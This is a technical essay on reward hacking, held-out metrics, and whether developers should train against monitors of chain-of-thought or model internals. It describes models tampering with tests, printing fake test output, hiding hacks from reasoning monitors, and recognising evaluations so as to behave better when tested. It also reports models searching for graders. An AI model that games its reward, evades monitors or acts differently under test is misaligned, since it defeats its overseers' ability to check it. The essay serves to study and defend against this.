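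*Embedded Agency* relates this failure to the difference between interpolation and extrapolation. Developers can estimate noise from the data they already have, but those data don't show whether the relationship between the metric and the goal changes outside them. This makes the failure harder to anticipate than noise, and it is also more damaging because the goal value can fall while the metric keeps rising. Gao and colleagues give answer length as an example. If longer answers were always better in a reward model's training data, the model may score longer answers higher even where the extra length no longer helps. They had seen policies write very long answers when people would have preferred short ones.

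### Symptoms and causes

*The Problem with Metrics is a Fundamental Problem for AI* (2020) describes causal Goodhart as a non-causal relationship between proxy and goal, so that changing one may not affect the other. For example, the coding assistant succeeds 62% of the time when it runs tests and 48% when it doesn't. Running the tests may help it find bugs, or it may run them only once it already has a promising fix, in which case the test runs are a result of being close to success.

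The log fits both explanations, but a bonus that made the assistant run the tests every time would have a different effect under each. If the whole gap is causal, overall success rises from 53.6% to 62%. If the whole gap is a symptom, overall success stays at 53.6%, and the success rate among rollouts with test runs drops from 62% to 53.6%. Test runs then no longer help predict success, even though the assistant hasn't cheated and running tests was already common in the log. Finding out which explanation is right takes an intervention, not a larger log, and that intervention belongs to the decision about promotion.

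### Exploiting the measurement

If the assistant gets a bonus for running the visible tests, it could replace them with one empty test that finishes instantly. It could also print text that resembles test output, if the detector only searches for such text. The policy creates this discrepancy during training, whereas in the earlier examples the flaw was there before training or the behaviour went too far. The log from before the measure was promoted to a reward may therefore contain no cases of it.

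"Adversarial" failures can arise without intent, because a few rollouts that happen to earn the bonus with an empty test are enough for the trick to spread. A more capable model might also figure out how the scoring works and look for a way around it. Gao and colleagues did not expect their 2022 experiments to capture this because their GPT-3-series models were too weak for such strategies, and they warned that their results might not hold for models capable of them.

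### When a proxy is unhackable

These four failures raise the question of whether any imperfect proxy is safe to optimise. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, gave a formal answer. Write $J_{\text{goal}}(\pi)$ and $J_{\text{proxy}}(\pi)$ for the expected total of the true reward and of the proxy reward under a policy $\pi$. The pair is *hackable* on a set of policies if the set contains two policies $\pi$ and $\pi'$ with

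$$J_{\text{proxy}}(\pi) < J_{\text{proxy}}(\pi') \quad \text{and} \quad J_{\text{goal}}(\pi) > J_{\text{goal}}(\pi')$$

Moving from $\pi$ to $\pi'$ raises the score on the proxy but lowers it on the goal. If no two policies are related this way, the proxy and the goal are an *unhackable* pair.

In their example, a robot can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, and each clean room is worth 1 to the robot's owner. A proxy that gives 1 point each for the attic and bedroom and nothing for the kitchen is unhackable, as long as the robot cleans each room completely or not at all. A proxy that counts only the attic is hackable, because cleaning just the attic earns more proxy reward than cleaning the other two rooms, even though the owner values those two rooms more.

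The proxy that was safe before becomes hackable if the robot can act at random. Suppose one policy always cleans the kitchen and cleans the attic and the bedroom 50% of the time each. Its expected proxy reward is 1 and its expected true reward is 2. Another policy never cleans the kitchen and cleans the attic and the bedroom 55% of the time each, so its expected proxy and true rewards are both 1.1. The second policy does better on the proxy but is worse for the owner.

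The main theorem of Skalse and colleagues shows that this isn't specific to the example. It applies to any set of policies that contains an *open set*, roughly a policy together with every sufficiently small change to its action probabilities. On such a set, two rewards can be unhackable only if one of them is constant or both rank all the policies identically. This is because expected reward is a linear function of how often a policy takes each action in each state. If two non-constant linear functions don't increase fastest in the same direction, some small change increases one and decreases the other, and an open set includes the policies that such a change produces.

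The theorem still applies to the sets of nearly optimal and nearly deterministic policies, because both contain open sets. For the same reason, it applies to the set of all policies within a fixed KL divergence of a reference model that gives every action some probability. A KL limit can bound how much damage a bad proxy does but can't make the proxy unhackable in this sense.

A proxy can be safe over a finite set of policies because the set may contain no change of policy that raises the proxy and lowers the true reward. Skalse and colleagues prove that for any finite set whose policies don't all behave alike, and for any true reward, an unhackable proxy exists that is not constant and does not just copy the true ranking. Suppose the coding assistant's developers only choose among three saved checkpoints. The engineers report success rates of 50%, 55% and 60%, and the judge's scores are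 2, 4 and 4. Switching to a checkpoint with a higher judge's score never makes the assistant worse. Training between those checkpoints is different, since each update can move the policy in a huge number of directions. The theorem also doesn't show how to recognise a safe proxy, which requires knowing the true reward.

Skalse and colleagues acknowledge that their definition may be too strict. It counts a proxy as hackable even if training would almost never find the only damaging move, and a hackable proxy doesn't have to lead to hacking. Their proofs also assume finite environments. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) starts from a weaker requirement, that the proxy correlates with the true reward under a reference policy. Under its definition, as restated in *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025), hacking occurs if the policy that scores best on the proxy does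 worse on the true reward than the reference policy.

Developers can approximate this check by comparing the trained assistant with the baseline, but the comparison can miss a decline later in training. For example, if success rises from 53.6% to 62% and then falls to 55%, the final policy still beats the baseline.

### Why the goal can rise and then fall

*Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Bai and colleagues, 2023) explains this pattern with geometry. It represents each policy as a point whose coordinates are how often the policy takes each action in each state, with later steps discounted. The possible points fill a polytope, a shape with flat sides. Each reward defines a direction, and a policy earns more of the reward the further it lies in that direction.

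A simplified coding assistant needs only two coordinates. Let $x$ be the share of its tokens that it spends on working out a fix and $y$ the share that it spends on running tests, with $x + y \le 1$. Suppose the goal is $2x + y$ and the proxy is $x + 2y$. The angle between the two directions is about 37 degrees, so the proxy is a good one. Training that always takes the steepest route up the proxy goes like this:

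| | $x$ | $y$ | Proxy | Goal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Token budget runs out | 0.4 | 0.6 | 1.6 | 1.4 |
| Highest proxy | 0 | 1 | 2.0 | 1.0 |

While there are tokens to spare, the assistant can run more tests and also do more work on the fix, so the proxy and the goal improve together. Once it is using the whole budget, it can run more tests only by doing less work on the fix, so the proxy rises while the goal falls. The formulas for both are the same as before, but the policy has reached a side of the polytope along which increasing the proxy decreases the goal.

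The early-stopping rule uses the slowdown at the side as a signal. The developers need an upper limit $\theta$ on the angle between the proxy and the goal. After each step they divide the gain in proxy reward by the distance the policy has moved, and they stop before the first step for which

$$\frac{\text{gain in proxy reward}}{\text{distance moved}} < \sin(\theta) \cdot \lVert R_{\text{proxy}} \rVert$$

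where $\lVert R_{\text{proxy}} \rVert$ is the length of the proxy's direction vector, after removing any part that doesn't affect the ranking of policies. In the example the length is 2.24 and $\sin\theta$ is 0.6, so the threshold is 1.34. The proxy gains 2.24 per unit of distance before the budget runs out and only 0.71 afterwards. The rule stops training at the turn, where the goal is 1.4.

Karwowski and colleagues tested all this in small artificial environments, such as grids and random decision problems, with randomly generated rewards and proxies at varying angles from them. The true reward rose and then fell in 19.3% of the experiments. That share depends on how they drew the rewards, so it isn't an estimate for language models. The stopping rule prevented the fall every time, but it lost between 10% and 44% of the reward on average, depending on the environment. It loses this much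 because it stops as soon as further optimisation might lower the reward under any goal within the angle.

Applying the rule to a language model would be hard. The developers would have to estimate the policy's position from rollouts, which takes a lot of compute and gives noisy results, and the guarantee no longer holds if their limit on the angle is too small. The more modest practical lesson is that the engineers' verdicts are worth rechecking when the policy keeps changing but the rewarded metric improves less and less.

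### How much selection is too much

Gao, Schulman and Hilton measured the rise and fall in language models. Human judgements were too expensive for the number of measurements they needed, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters instead and called its score the gold reward. They labelled 100,000 pairs of answers with this model and used them to train and validate smaller proxy reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. Then they optimised against the proxies and recorded the gold reward.

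One of their two methods was best-of-$n$ selection, which draws $n$ answers and keeps the one with the highest proxy score. Its KL divergence from the original policy is $\log n - (n-1)/n$. With $d$ as the square root of that divergence, the gain in gold reward followed

$$\text{gain} = d(\alpha - \beta d)$$

where $\alpha$ and $\beta$ depend on the proxy. The slope of this curve is $\alpha - 2\beta d$, so the gain peaks at $d = \alpha/(2\beta)$, with a height of $\alpha^2/(4\beta)$. At twice that distance the whole gain has gone. With invented values of $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0.25$, the peak is at $d = 2$:

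| Answers drawn | $d$ | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 1.10 | 0.80 |
| 147 | 2.00 | 1.00 |
| 1,000 | 2.43 | 0.95 |
| 60,000 | 3.16 | 0.66 |

Here eight answers achieve 80% of the possible gain. Gao and colleagues chose the formula after seeing results for up to 1,000 answers, then used it to successfully predict results for up to 60,000. They attribute the shortfall in $\alpha$ to noise and most of the $\beta$ term to movement outside the range that the reward model had learned. Larger proxies had a smaller $\beta$.

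For reinforcement learning, the gold reward followed a different curve, $d(\alpha - \beta \log d)$, which peaks at $d = e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}$. Reinforcement learning also needed far more KL divergence than best-of-$n$ selection to reach a similar result, so a KL limit that is safe for best-of-$n$ can't be carried over to a training run. In these experiments, adding a KL penalty had the same effect on the gold reward as stopping early.

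These older results come from one kind of task and used a reward model in place of people. Later work has confirmed the general pattern. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the reinforcement-learning curve also fits methods that train directly on preferences without a separate reward model. It used GPT-4's judgements in place of the gold reward. Correcting for length didn't remove the over-optimisation and may have made it worse, which suggests that fixing one known flaw in a proxy isn't enough to prevent over-optimisation.

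According to a theorem in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues, 2025), the true reward under best-of-$n$ changes direction at most once as $n$ grows. It may rise throughout, fall throughout, rise and then fall, or fall and then rise. The paper uses this result to search for the best $n$.

The theorem is stated for any bounded true reward, which is too broad. Suppose an answer is worth 1 if its proxy score lies between the 60th and 70th percentiles or in the top 0.01%, and 0 otherwise. If we sample $n$ answers and keep the one with the highest proxy score, its expected value is 0.10 for $n = 1$, 0.13 for $n = 2$, 0.02 for $n = 10$ and 0.63 for $n = 10{,}000$, so it rises, falls and rises again. The case is contrived, but developers should check a few values of $n$ on both sides of an apparent peak.

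Gao and colleagues found that more preference data helped, but they had no clean formula for how much. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, derive a limit on the achievable gain that grows roughly as $\sqrt{\min(\log M, K)}$, where $M$ is the number of comparisons used to train the proxy and $K$ is the KL budget. Once $K$ exceeds about $\log M$, a larger KL budget doesn't raise the limit unless the proxy is also trained on more comparisons.

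Aouad and colleagues tested how the highest gain depends on the number of comparisons, $M$, using a gold model of 70 billion parameters, proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion, and up to 300,000 comparisons. The highest gain followed $\sqrt{\log M}$ closely, although plain $\log M$ fitted about as well for the smallest proxy. Under the square-root formula, increasing $M$ from 600 to 300,000 raises the highest gain by only about 40%. They tested best-of-$n$ and a reweighting of sampled answers that imitates reinforcement learning with a KL penalty. They didn't train any policies or use human preferences, so their formula still needs testing on a run like the coding assistant's.

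### Incentives when part of the job goes unmeasured

*Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) discusses an earlier version of the coding assistant's token problem, which arose in proposals to pay teachers according to their pupils' test scores. Supporters expected teachers to work harder. Critics expected them to neglect curiosity, creative thinking and communication, which the tests did not measure, and thought a fixed wage would be better than pay based on the tests alone.

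In Holmstrom and Milgrom's model, an employee divides effort among several tasks. The employer sees noisy measures of some tasks and offers a wage that rises with them. The main results assume that the burden on the employee depends only on total effort, so a bonus for one task draws effort away from the rest. The best contract can then be a fixed wage, even when the employer has good measures of some tasks. More generally, the harder the competing tasks are to measure, the weaker the incentive on the measurable one should be.

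The best incentive can be exactly zero. Suppose a teacher will work 40 hours a week for a fixed wage and doesn't mind how the time is divided. The school needs both tested skills and curiosity, and values $x$ hours on one and $y$ on the other at $\sqrt{xy}$. On a fixed wage, the teacher spends 20 hours on each as the school asks, which is worth 20 to the school. With any bonus for test scores, the teacher earns most by spending every hour on tested skills, which is worth 0. A larger bonus might raise the total to 60 hours, but the value would still be 0 because all of them would go to tested skills.

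The coding assistant also has a limited number of tokens. Test runs are easy to count, while maintainable design is hard to measure automatically. A bonus for test runs can therefore shift tokens away from design, even if running tests is useful in itself. Holmstrom and Milgrom note that an employer can encourage a task by rewarding it or by removing the incentives on tasks that compete with it. Giving test runs zero weight in the reward removes an incentive that competes with design. The developers can still see from the log how often the assistant runs tests, without changing what it works on.

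The analogy is weaker in other respects. The teacher's fixed wage works only because the teacher will do a reasonable job without a bonus. A policy has no professional standards, only the habits it acquired in earlier training, and GRPO gets no signal if every reward is equal. The coding assistant would still be rewarded for passing the hidden tests, which is already a strong incentive on a measurable task, so the economic result is relevant to whether to add another reward.

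Effort is no personal burden for a policy either. The closest equivalents are limits on tokens and on what the model can learn, and these don't always constrain it. If the assistant has tokens to spare, it can run more tests without designing less carefully, as it did in the geometric example before the budget ran out. The conflict also develops more gradually, because the policy changes over many updates, and only towards behaviour that appears in its rollouts, whereas the teacher changes plans as soon as they read the contract. Developers can read those rollouts, try a small bonus for a few hundred steps and go back to an earlier checkpoint if the engineers' verdicts get worse. A school can't undo a year of teaching, so experimenting with a bonus is much less risky for the developers than for the school.

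## Keeping a measure out of training so that it stays evidence

Trying a small bonus and removing it if it fails is safe only when the developers can trust the measure they use to detect failure. For the coding assistant, that measure is the engineers' verdicts. A *held-out metric* is a diagnostic metric that developers keep out of the reward so that they can use it to check the other metrics. They have to keep it out even when they use it to find a behaviour they would like to train away.

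Suppose the tampering detector shows that tampering has risen from 1% of rollouts to 5%. The developers could subtract a penalty from the reward for every flagged rollout. Or they could keep the detector out of the reward, discard the run, retrain with some other change, and check the new model with the same detector.

### Discarding failures or penalising them

In 2025 the researcher Matt MacDermott argued that these two uses of a detector differ in kind, and that the second isn't just a gentler version of the first. The 2026 post *Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?* summarises his example, which is about whether a model is *aligned*, meaning that it has the aims its developers intended. The developers have a list of training ideas, of which one in ten yields an aligned model. They also have a test that 90% of aligned models pass and 90% of misaligned models fail. If they try 100 ideas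 and test each finished model once, they should expect:

| | Pass | Fail | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aligned | 9 | 1 | 10 |
| Misaligned | 9 | 81 | 90 |
| Total | 18 | 82 | 100 |

Half of the models that pass are aligned. So if the developers discard every failure and try another idea until a model passes, that model has a 50% chance of being aligned, five times the base rate.

Suppose they penalise failing the test during training. MacDermott assumes that, for any misaligned model that fails, some small change to its parameters would make it pass but leave it misaligned. Training makes small changes to the parameters, so the penalty will probably produce such a model. In the extreme case all 100 models pass, 10 of them are aligned, and a pass means only a 10% chance of alignment. MacDermott is more certain of the 50% than of the 10%, because the 50% follows from Bayes' rule, while the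 10% depends on the path that training takes, which nobody can predict with certainty.

He also gives an everyday version. Alice and Bob each want to give a million pounds to a French speaker, and their test is whether someone can translate one sentence. Alice stops people in the street and asks them to translate it, and the first to succeed does speak French. Bob puts up a poster announcing the sentence and the prize. The first person to walk past looks up the translation and collects the money, whether or not they speak French. Both use the same test, but Bob's candidates can adapt to it before they take it.

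For the coding assistant, the small change might be to alter a settings file so that the failing tests no longer run, instead of editing the test files. If the judge seldom recognises this, penalising flagged rollouts would favour the settings change over the tampering that the judge catches. Discarding whole runs doesn't push any run towards the settings change.

The 50% depends heavily on the assumed numbers. MacDermott accepts that if only 1% of ideas work and aligned models are just twice as likely to pass, a model that passes has only a 2% chance of being aligned. Several weak tests could together make a strong one if their errors are independent. With a 1% base rate, it takes seven such tests to bring the chance above 50%. But if aligned models pass each test 80% of the time and misaligned models 40%, only about one run in 270 passes all seven, so a company that can afford only five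 runs can't use such a filter.

The example also assumes that training ideas succeed or fail independently. In practice, the same people think of them, using the same methods and similar data, so there may be a good chance that most of them work and a good chance that almost none do. In an extreme case, there is a 10% chance that every idea works and a 90% chance that none does. A model that passes on the first attempt still has a 50% chance of being aligned. That chance falls to 10% for a pass on the second attempt and about 1% for a pass on the third, because each failure is evidence that none of the ideas work. Developers who always continue until a model passes end up with an aligned model 10% of the time, the same as with no test.

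The number of discarded runs belongs in the record next to the final result. A pass is much weaker evidence if 11 earlier versions failed the same test and the twelfth differs from them only in a few settings.

### When training on the test is still worth it

A published reply to MacDermott argues that holding a test out is sometimes better and sometimes worse than training on it. It uses odds, the chance that something is true divided by the chance that it is false. A 10% chance is odds of 1 to 9, or 1/9. For any way of training,

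$$\text{odds of alignment after passing} = \text{base odds} \times \frac{P(\text{pass} \mid \text{aligned})}{P(\text{pass} \mid \text{misaligned})}$$

The fraction on the right is the *likelihood ratio*, which measures how well the test separates the two kinds of model. In MacDermott's example it is 0.9/0.1 = 9, so the odds after passing are 1/9 × 9 = 1, a 50% chance.

Training on the test can change both factors. It usually lowers the likelihood ratio, since more misaligned models learn to pass. But it may also raise the base odds, since some models that would have been misaligned may become aligned. Training on the test wins if the base odds rise by a larger factor than the ratio falls. Starting from MacDermott's numbers, the break-even points are:

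| Likelihood ratio after training on the test | Base rate needed to beat 50% |
|---|---|
| 9 (the test is as good as before) | above 10% |
| 6 | above 14% |
| 3 | above 25% |
| 1 (the test is useless) | above 50% |
| 0.5 (a pass is a bad sign) | above 67% |

Training that makes the test useless has to raise the share of aligned models from 10% to more than 50%. If the ratio only falls from 9 to 3, raising the share to 25% is enough. The outcome in the last row can happen when the test is badly designed. For example, rewarding the coding assistant for reporting few mistakes would penalise an honest assistant for every error it admits and give a dishonest one full marks.

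The break-even is much lower for a weak test. With a base rate of 1% and a ratio of 2, a model that passes the held-out test has about a 2% chance of being good. Training on the test is therefore better if it raises the base rate above 2%, even if the test then becomes useless. Developers have little to lose by training on a weak test. A test that sharply separates good models from bad ones is more useful outside the reward, although developers will be most tempted to train on it.

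The number of runs they can afford matters too. In MacDermott's example one run in 5.6 passes on average. Suppose that the developers stop at the first pass, and that if nothing passes before the budget runs out they release the last model anyway:

| Runs they can afford | Chance that one passes | Chance that the released model is aligned |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 18% | 10% |
| 2 | 33% | 17% |
| 3 | 45% | 23% |
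| 5 | 63% | 32% |
| 10 | 86% | 43% |

If training on the test doubled the base rate to 20% and made the test useless, it would be the better choice only for developers with one or two runs. This assumes that they would release a model that had failed. If they are willing to release nothing, the held-out test is more valuable, because they can use it to decide whether to release a model at all.

The size of the penalty also matters, according to the reply. If ordinary training already strongly favours visible misbehaviour, a small penalty may hardly change which models come out, so it neither spoils the test nor improves the model. Timing can matter too, because an early, weak version of a model may be unable to fake a test that a later version could fake easily. Rewarding good results on the test early might therefore change what the model becomes, but make the test useless later. This is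 a hypothesis, as is MacDermott's 10%. The formula can be used to compare the two approaches, but the numbers have to come from experiments.

Two pieces of advice in the reply hold either way. Where developers can guarantee a property by design, they should do so rather than test for it. If the coding assistant's test files are read-only, a metric that counts edits to them is no longer useful, but developers no longer need it. And developers who have the resources to discard runs should use the failures to learn which training ideas are bad, instead of picking at random from the same list until something passes.

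### Selection through the logs

Keeping a metric out of the reward doesn't remove all selection pressure on it. The coding assistant's developers look at the tampering rate when they choose which checkpoint to release, which learning rate to use next time and which tasks to drop from the training set. Each of these choices favours models that score well on the metric, whether or not they really tamper less. MacDermott concedes that in real validation, people use earlier scores to decide what to try next and can overfit to the measure they check against, though in ordinary machine learning this is much less of a problem than overfitting to the training data.

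The best-of-$n$ formula, $\log n - (n-1)/n$, can put a number on this pressure if whole runs take the place of answers. Suppose the developers train $n$ models in the same way except for random variation, and keep the one with the best score on a held-out metric. The distribution of the model they keep then differs from that of a randomly chosen run by these amounts:

| Runs compared | KL divergence (nats) |
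|---|---|
| 2 | 0.19 |
| 5 | 0.81 |
| 20 | 2.05 |
| 100 | 3.62 |
| 1,000 | 5.91 |

The formula is exact if no two runs tie. With ties, the divergence is smaller. Choosing the best of $n$ runs also makes any property of a run at most $n$ times as likely. If one run in 1,000 happens to produce a model that fools the metric, the best of 20 runs will have produced such a model at most 2% of the time.

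A reward has no such limit because its effects compound. Suppose a trick that exploits the metric appears in 0.1% of rollouts, and each update raises its odds by 5%. After 200 updates, it appears in about 95% of rollouts. A reward also uses the metric far more often. Choosing one of 20 runs uses it for a single decision, while a training run with 1,000 updates and 512 rollouts per update would use it 512,000 times to help decide which outputs become more likely.

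The 2.05 nats shouldn't be compared directly with the KL divergence in a training log, because they measure a change in which run the developers end up with, whereas the logged KL measures a change in what one policy writes. GRPO may accumulate a good deal of that KL without any selection between runs.

Selection can also compound, though more slowly. If developers pick the best of 20 variants, make 20 new variants of the winner and repeat this for five rounds in all, the total can reach about 10.2 nats, and the limit on how much likelier a property can become rises from 20 times to 3.2 million times. An automatic search over hundreds of settings reaches this level without anyone noticing. A team that uses one metric to make decisions every week should therefore keep at least one other that it rarely consults, and record each decision that relied on the rarely used one.

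*Screening*, or dropping flagged rollouts before each update, can let pressure build up as it does with a reward, because the detector determines what the policy learns from at every step. MacDermott's rejection of failed models may look similar, but discarding a finished model doesn't affect what that model learns.

### Written reasoning and internal activations

People disagree most about holding out measures that use two sources of evidence about *why* a model does something. One is its *chain of thought*, the reasoning it writes before it answers or acts. The other is its internal activations, the numbers it computes while processing text. A *monitor*, a classifier that flags a behaviour in rollouts, may read either one. A *probe* is a small classifier that reads activations. Comparing files can show that the coding assistant changed a test, but its chain of thought may show whether it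 did so to hide a bug.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the risks of advanced AI, objected to training on such evidence in 2022 because, in his view, optimising against a detector of bad thoughts produces some better thoughts and some bad thoughts that are harder to detect. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz called such training "the most forbidden technique" in 2025. His rule is to train only on the final output, never on the method that produced it or the tools developers use to inspect that method. *Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?* quotes both writers.

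Experiments give this worry some support. In *CoT Monitoring*, Baker and colleagues found that adding a monitor of the model's written reasoning to the reward can help under light optimisation, but that the model can also learn to keep hacking without revealing it there. Drori and colleagues found that training on outputs alone can also make written reasoning less informative, so Mowshowitz's rule doesn't fully protect it.

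Neel Nanda, who leads research on model internals at Google DeepMind, argued in 2026 that researchers should study how to use internals in training. He says that all training applies pressure to some proxy for what developers want, and that there is no fundamental reason to allow training on outputs but forbid training on internals. Some goals may also be easier to specify using internals, such as getting a model to do the right thing for the right reason rather than only because it knows someone is watching.

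Bronson Schoen, a safety researcher, replied that the important thing is to keep one detector out of training. Developers who train on outputs can still check the model's reasoning, and those who train on reasoning can still check its activations. But if they train on activations and the bad behaviour disappears, they have no deeper level to check. Schoen also expects companies to adopt any useful technique of this kind unless someone has already shown that it hides misbehaviour, and he thinks this puts the burden of proof on the wrong side.

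Nanda answered that there are many ways to read a model's internals. If training defeats a simple probe, a more complex one may still work, and so may a probe for a different concept. He is more worried about retraining the probe during the run, for instance every 100 steps. A fixed probe trains the model to evade only one detector, and developers can probably train a fresh probe afterwards to check the result. A probe that keeps adapting may push the model towards activations that no probe can easily read. But Nanda thinks retraining would also make the technique more effective.

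The disagreement depends on whether detectors fail together. Nanda's argument requires a fresh probe to work after training has defeated the old one, and Schoen doubts that developers would confirm this before relying on the new probe. Researchers can find out by training a model with known misbehaviour against one detector, then testing whether the others still detect it. Until they have done this for a particular pair of detectors, I would treat the second probe as a weaker check than an independent one, since it reads the same activations as the first.

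*Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?* argues that developers should use some of their proxies for training and keep the rest for evaluation. This works if the held-out proxies catch most of the misbehaviour that the rewarded ones miss. For the coding assistant, developers could include a comparison of test files before and after each rollout in the reward, and keep the engineers' verdicts and a monitor of the assistant's reasoning for evaluation.

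The post also suggests that with enough different detectors, it might be safe to train against all of them, because behaving well could be easier to learn than fooling every detector at once. This may be true, but developers who trained against every detector would have no independent way to confirm it. The post describes its overall view as a "weak current guess". It supports training away careless work and reward hacking more strongly than training away *scheming*, in which a model covertly pursues its own aims. Developers who catch a model scheming should probably not deploy it.

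The choice of which measure of the reasoning to include in the reward also matters. The post cites a framework by Kaufmann and colleagues for judging whether a reward for the reasoning conflicts with the reward for the output. If tampering helps the coding assistant pass, a penalty for *mentioning* tampering conflicts with the main reward, and the assistant can satisfy both by tampering silently. A bonus for writing its reasoning in plain English creates no such conflict. The framework predicts that only conflicting rewards should make the reasoning less useful to a monitor.

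### What the laboratories say they do

OpenAI's stated policy on written reasoning is close to Mowshowitz's rule. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September 2026, proposes that developers be required to produce structured safety documentation before they continue any reinforcement-learning run on a frontier model. According to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, the guidelines say that automated graders should not see a model's step-by-step reasoning, and recommend adjusting graders to penalise models that exploit their training environments. Under this approach, visible exploits count in the reward, and the reasoning stays available as a check. Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned* includes the heading "Prevent training on chain-of-thought".

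The reason, given in an earlier OpenAI report, *Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL*, is that a model may learn to write misleading reasoning if its reward depends on that reasoning. OpenAI had sometimes broken its own policy by accident. In Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”*, the outside reviewers mostly agree with OpenAI's analysis of these accidents. According to *Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?*, Anthropic has also accidentally trained on written reasoning more than once. A policy of holding a measure out therefore needs a technical check on what each grader can read.

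A developer can hide a model's reasoning from graders and still train on reasoning at another stage. In deliberative alignment, OpenAI first trains a model to imitate reasoning written by a copy of itself that was instructed to consider the relevant safety rules. Only the later reinforcement-learning stage hides the reasoning from the grader. The post argues that this is probably fine, because imitation gives the model little room to learn hidden reasoning, but acknowledges that the argument is vague.

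OpenAI also measures whether the reasoning remains useful. In *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026), it says it evaluates *monitorability*, or how reliably monitors can detect mistakes and unsafe behaviour, during training and before deployment. It has published some of the datasets and code, and has added results for older models, back to o3, to their system cards (the safety reports that accompany its models). Some of the evaluations use private data, so others can repeat only part of the work.

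The Indian Express reports that, under the September guidelines, developers should also track whether models recognise that they are being tested, and should set thresholds that block further progress. If a run crosses such a threshold and the developers adjust the data until the next run doesn't, they are selecting on a held-out metric. The resulting model may recognise tests less often, or it may just mention it less often.

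### Tests that models learn to recognise

That last possibility means a held-out test can become weaker evidence even if nobody trains on it or selects by it. In MacDermott's example, a misaligned model has a 10% chance of passing. Suppose that later models recognise the test half the time, and that misaligned ones always behave well when they do. A misaligned model then passes 55% of the time. If aligned models still pass 90% of the time, the likelihood ratio falls from 9 to about 1.6, and the chance that a passing model is aligned falls from 50% to about 15%.

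A 2025 study by Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, and OpenAI shows why this is hard to rule out. The researchers built 26 evaluations of covert actions, such as lying, sabotage or deliberately underperforming. They trained two OpenAI models against only one type of covert behaviour and then measured all of them:

| | o3 before | o3 after | o4-mini before | o4-mini after |
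|---|---|---|---|---|
| Covert actions | 13.0% | 0.4% | 8.7% | 0.3% |
| Reasoning that mentions being tested | 2.3% | 4.5% | 0.9% | 5.5% |

Covert actions fell by a factor of about 30, including on kinds of behaviour the training had not covered. But remarks such as "this might be an alignment test" also became more common in the models' reasoning. When the researchers added or removed such remarks, the rate of covert actions changed, so part of the improvement probably came from the models recognising the tests.

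It is unclear how much of the fall in covert actions is due to test awareness. For o3, covert actions fell by 12.6 percentage points, while mentions of testing rose by only 2.2. If awareness affected only the rollouts that mention it, and the two rates cover comparable rollouts, it could explain at most about a sixth of the fall. But a model may recognise a test without writing that down, and those cases don't appear in the second row. The study supports a real improvement of unknown size, but 0.4% is not a reliable estimate of how often o3 would act covertly when it believed nobody was testing it.

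Awareness of being tested also rose without anti-scheming training. In a separate run, OpenAI trained a model for capabilities, with no safety training, and the share of its reasoning that mentioned being tested rose from 2% to 20.6%. Late in that run, the model often reasoned about a "grader" and tried to find it, in many environments. This makes sense because every reinforcement-learning task has a scoring function, and a model that works out what the function checks may score higher. The coding assistant could learn to look for hidden tests in the same way, then behave differently whenever a task looks like an evaluation.

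Anthropic ran into this problem with Claude Sonnet 4.5. The measured rate of misalignment on the company's existing alignment tests fell to 0%, but the model had also become much better at recognising tests. When researchers subtracted a direction in its activations associated with this recognition, the measured rate rose to about 8%. The subtraction only partly suppressed the recognition, so the rate without any recognition could be higher still. Disturbing the activations might also have caused some of the misbehaviour, so such a comparison needs a control in which researchers subtract an unrelated direction of the same size.

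This is a practical argument for Schoen's side of the dispute. The behavioural test had stopped working, but the researchers could partly repair it because they could still find a direction for test awareness in the model's activations. If they had trained the model against a probe for test awareness, that direction might have disappeared.

The problem has continued in newer models. OpenAI's system card for GPT-6.2 Astra, quoted in Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, reports more signs of test awareness than in GPT-6 Astra and, in some tests, a better ability to evade monitoring of its reasoning. The two models performed similarly on most alignment evaluations. If the newer one detects those evaluations more often, similar scores don't show that it behaves as well in ordinary use.

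For the coding assistant, the best protection is to take the held-out sample from ordinary work. The assistant may recognise a staged task with an obvious chance to cheat as a test, but a real user request that engineers read only afterwards gives it far fewer clues. Real requests will contain fewer strong incentives to cheat, so the developers need a larger sample, and they should still compare it with the staged tasks. If tampering stays level in real work but disappears from the staged tasks, the assistant has probably learned to recognise the staged ones.

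## Experiments in which measures of behaviour were put into the reward

MacDermott's case for holding a test out of training depends on a guess that penalising models for failing the test mostly produces models that pass it but are otherwise no better. Several experiments have put a measure of behaviour into the reward. The unwanted behaviour nearly disappeared in some of them, while in others the model continued it but stopped triggering the detector.

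### Three environments with known loopholes

Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026), in *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, ran the most systematic comparison of ways to use a monitor. (Nanda is the researcher who defended work on training with model internals.) They trained Qwen3-4B, an open model with 4 billion parameters, in three environments:

| Environment | Reward | Loophole |
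|---|---|---|
| Coding | 3.0 for passing the tests, 0.5 for code that compiles | The model's code can replace the function that runs the tests |
| Medical chat | 1.0 for matching a physician's answer, 0.5 for a wrong answer that matches the patient's suggestion | Agreeing with a patient who is wrong |
| Biographies | Number of facts, share that are true, writing quality | The number of facts counts double, so inventing them pays |

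No prompt told the model to use the loopholes. Each design had ten runs with different random seeds, and each GRPO step used 16 attempts at 16 prompts. The model answered without writing any reasoning first, so the monitors could use only its answers and activations. A coding run counted as hacked if hacks outnumbered correct answers, or if the success rate fell below half the untrained model's.

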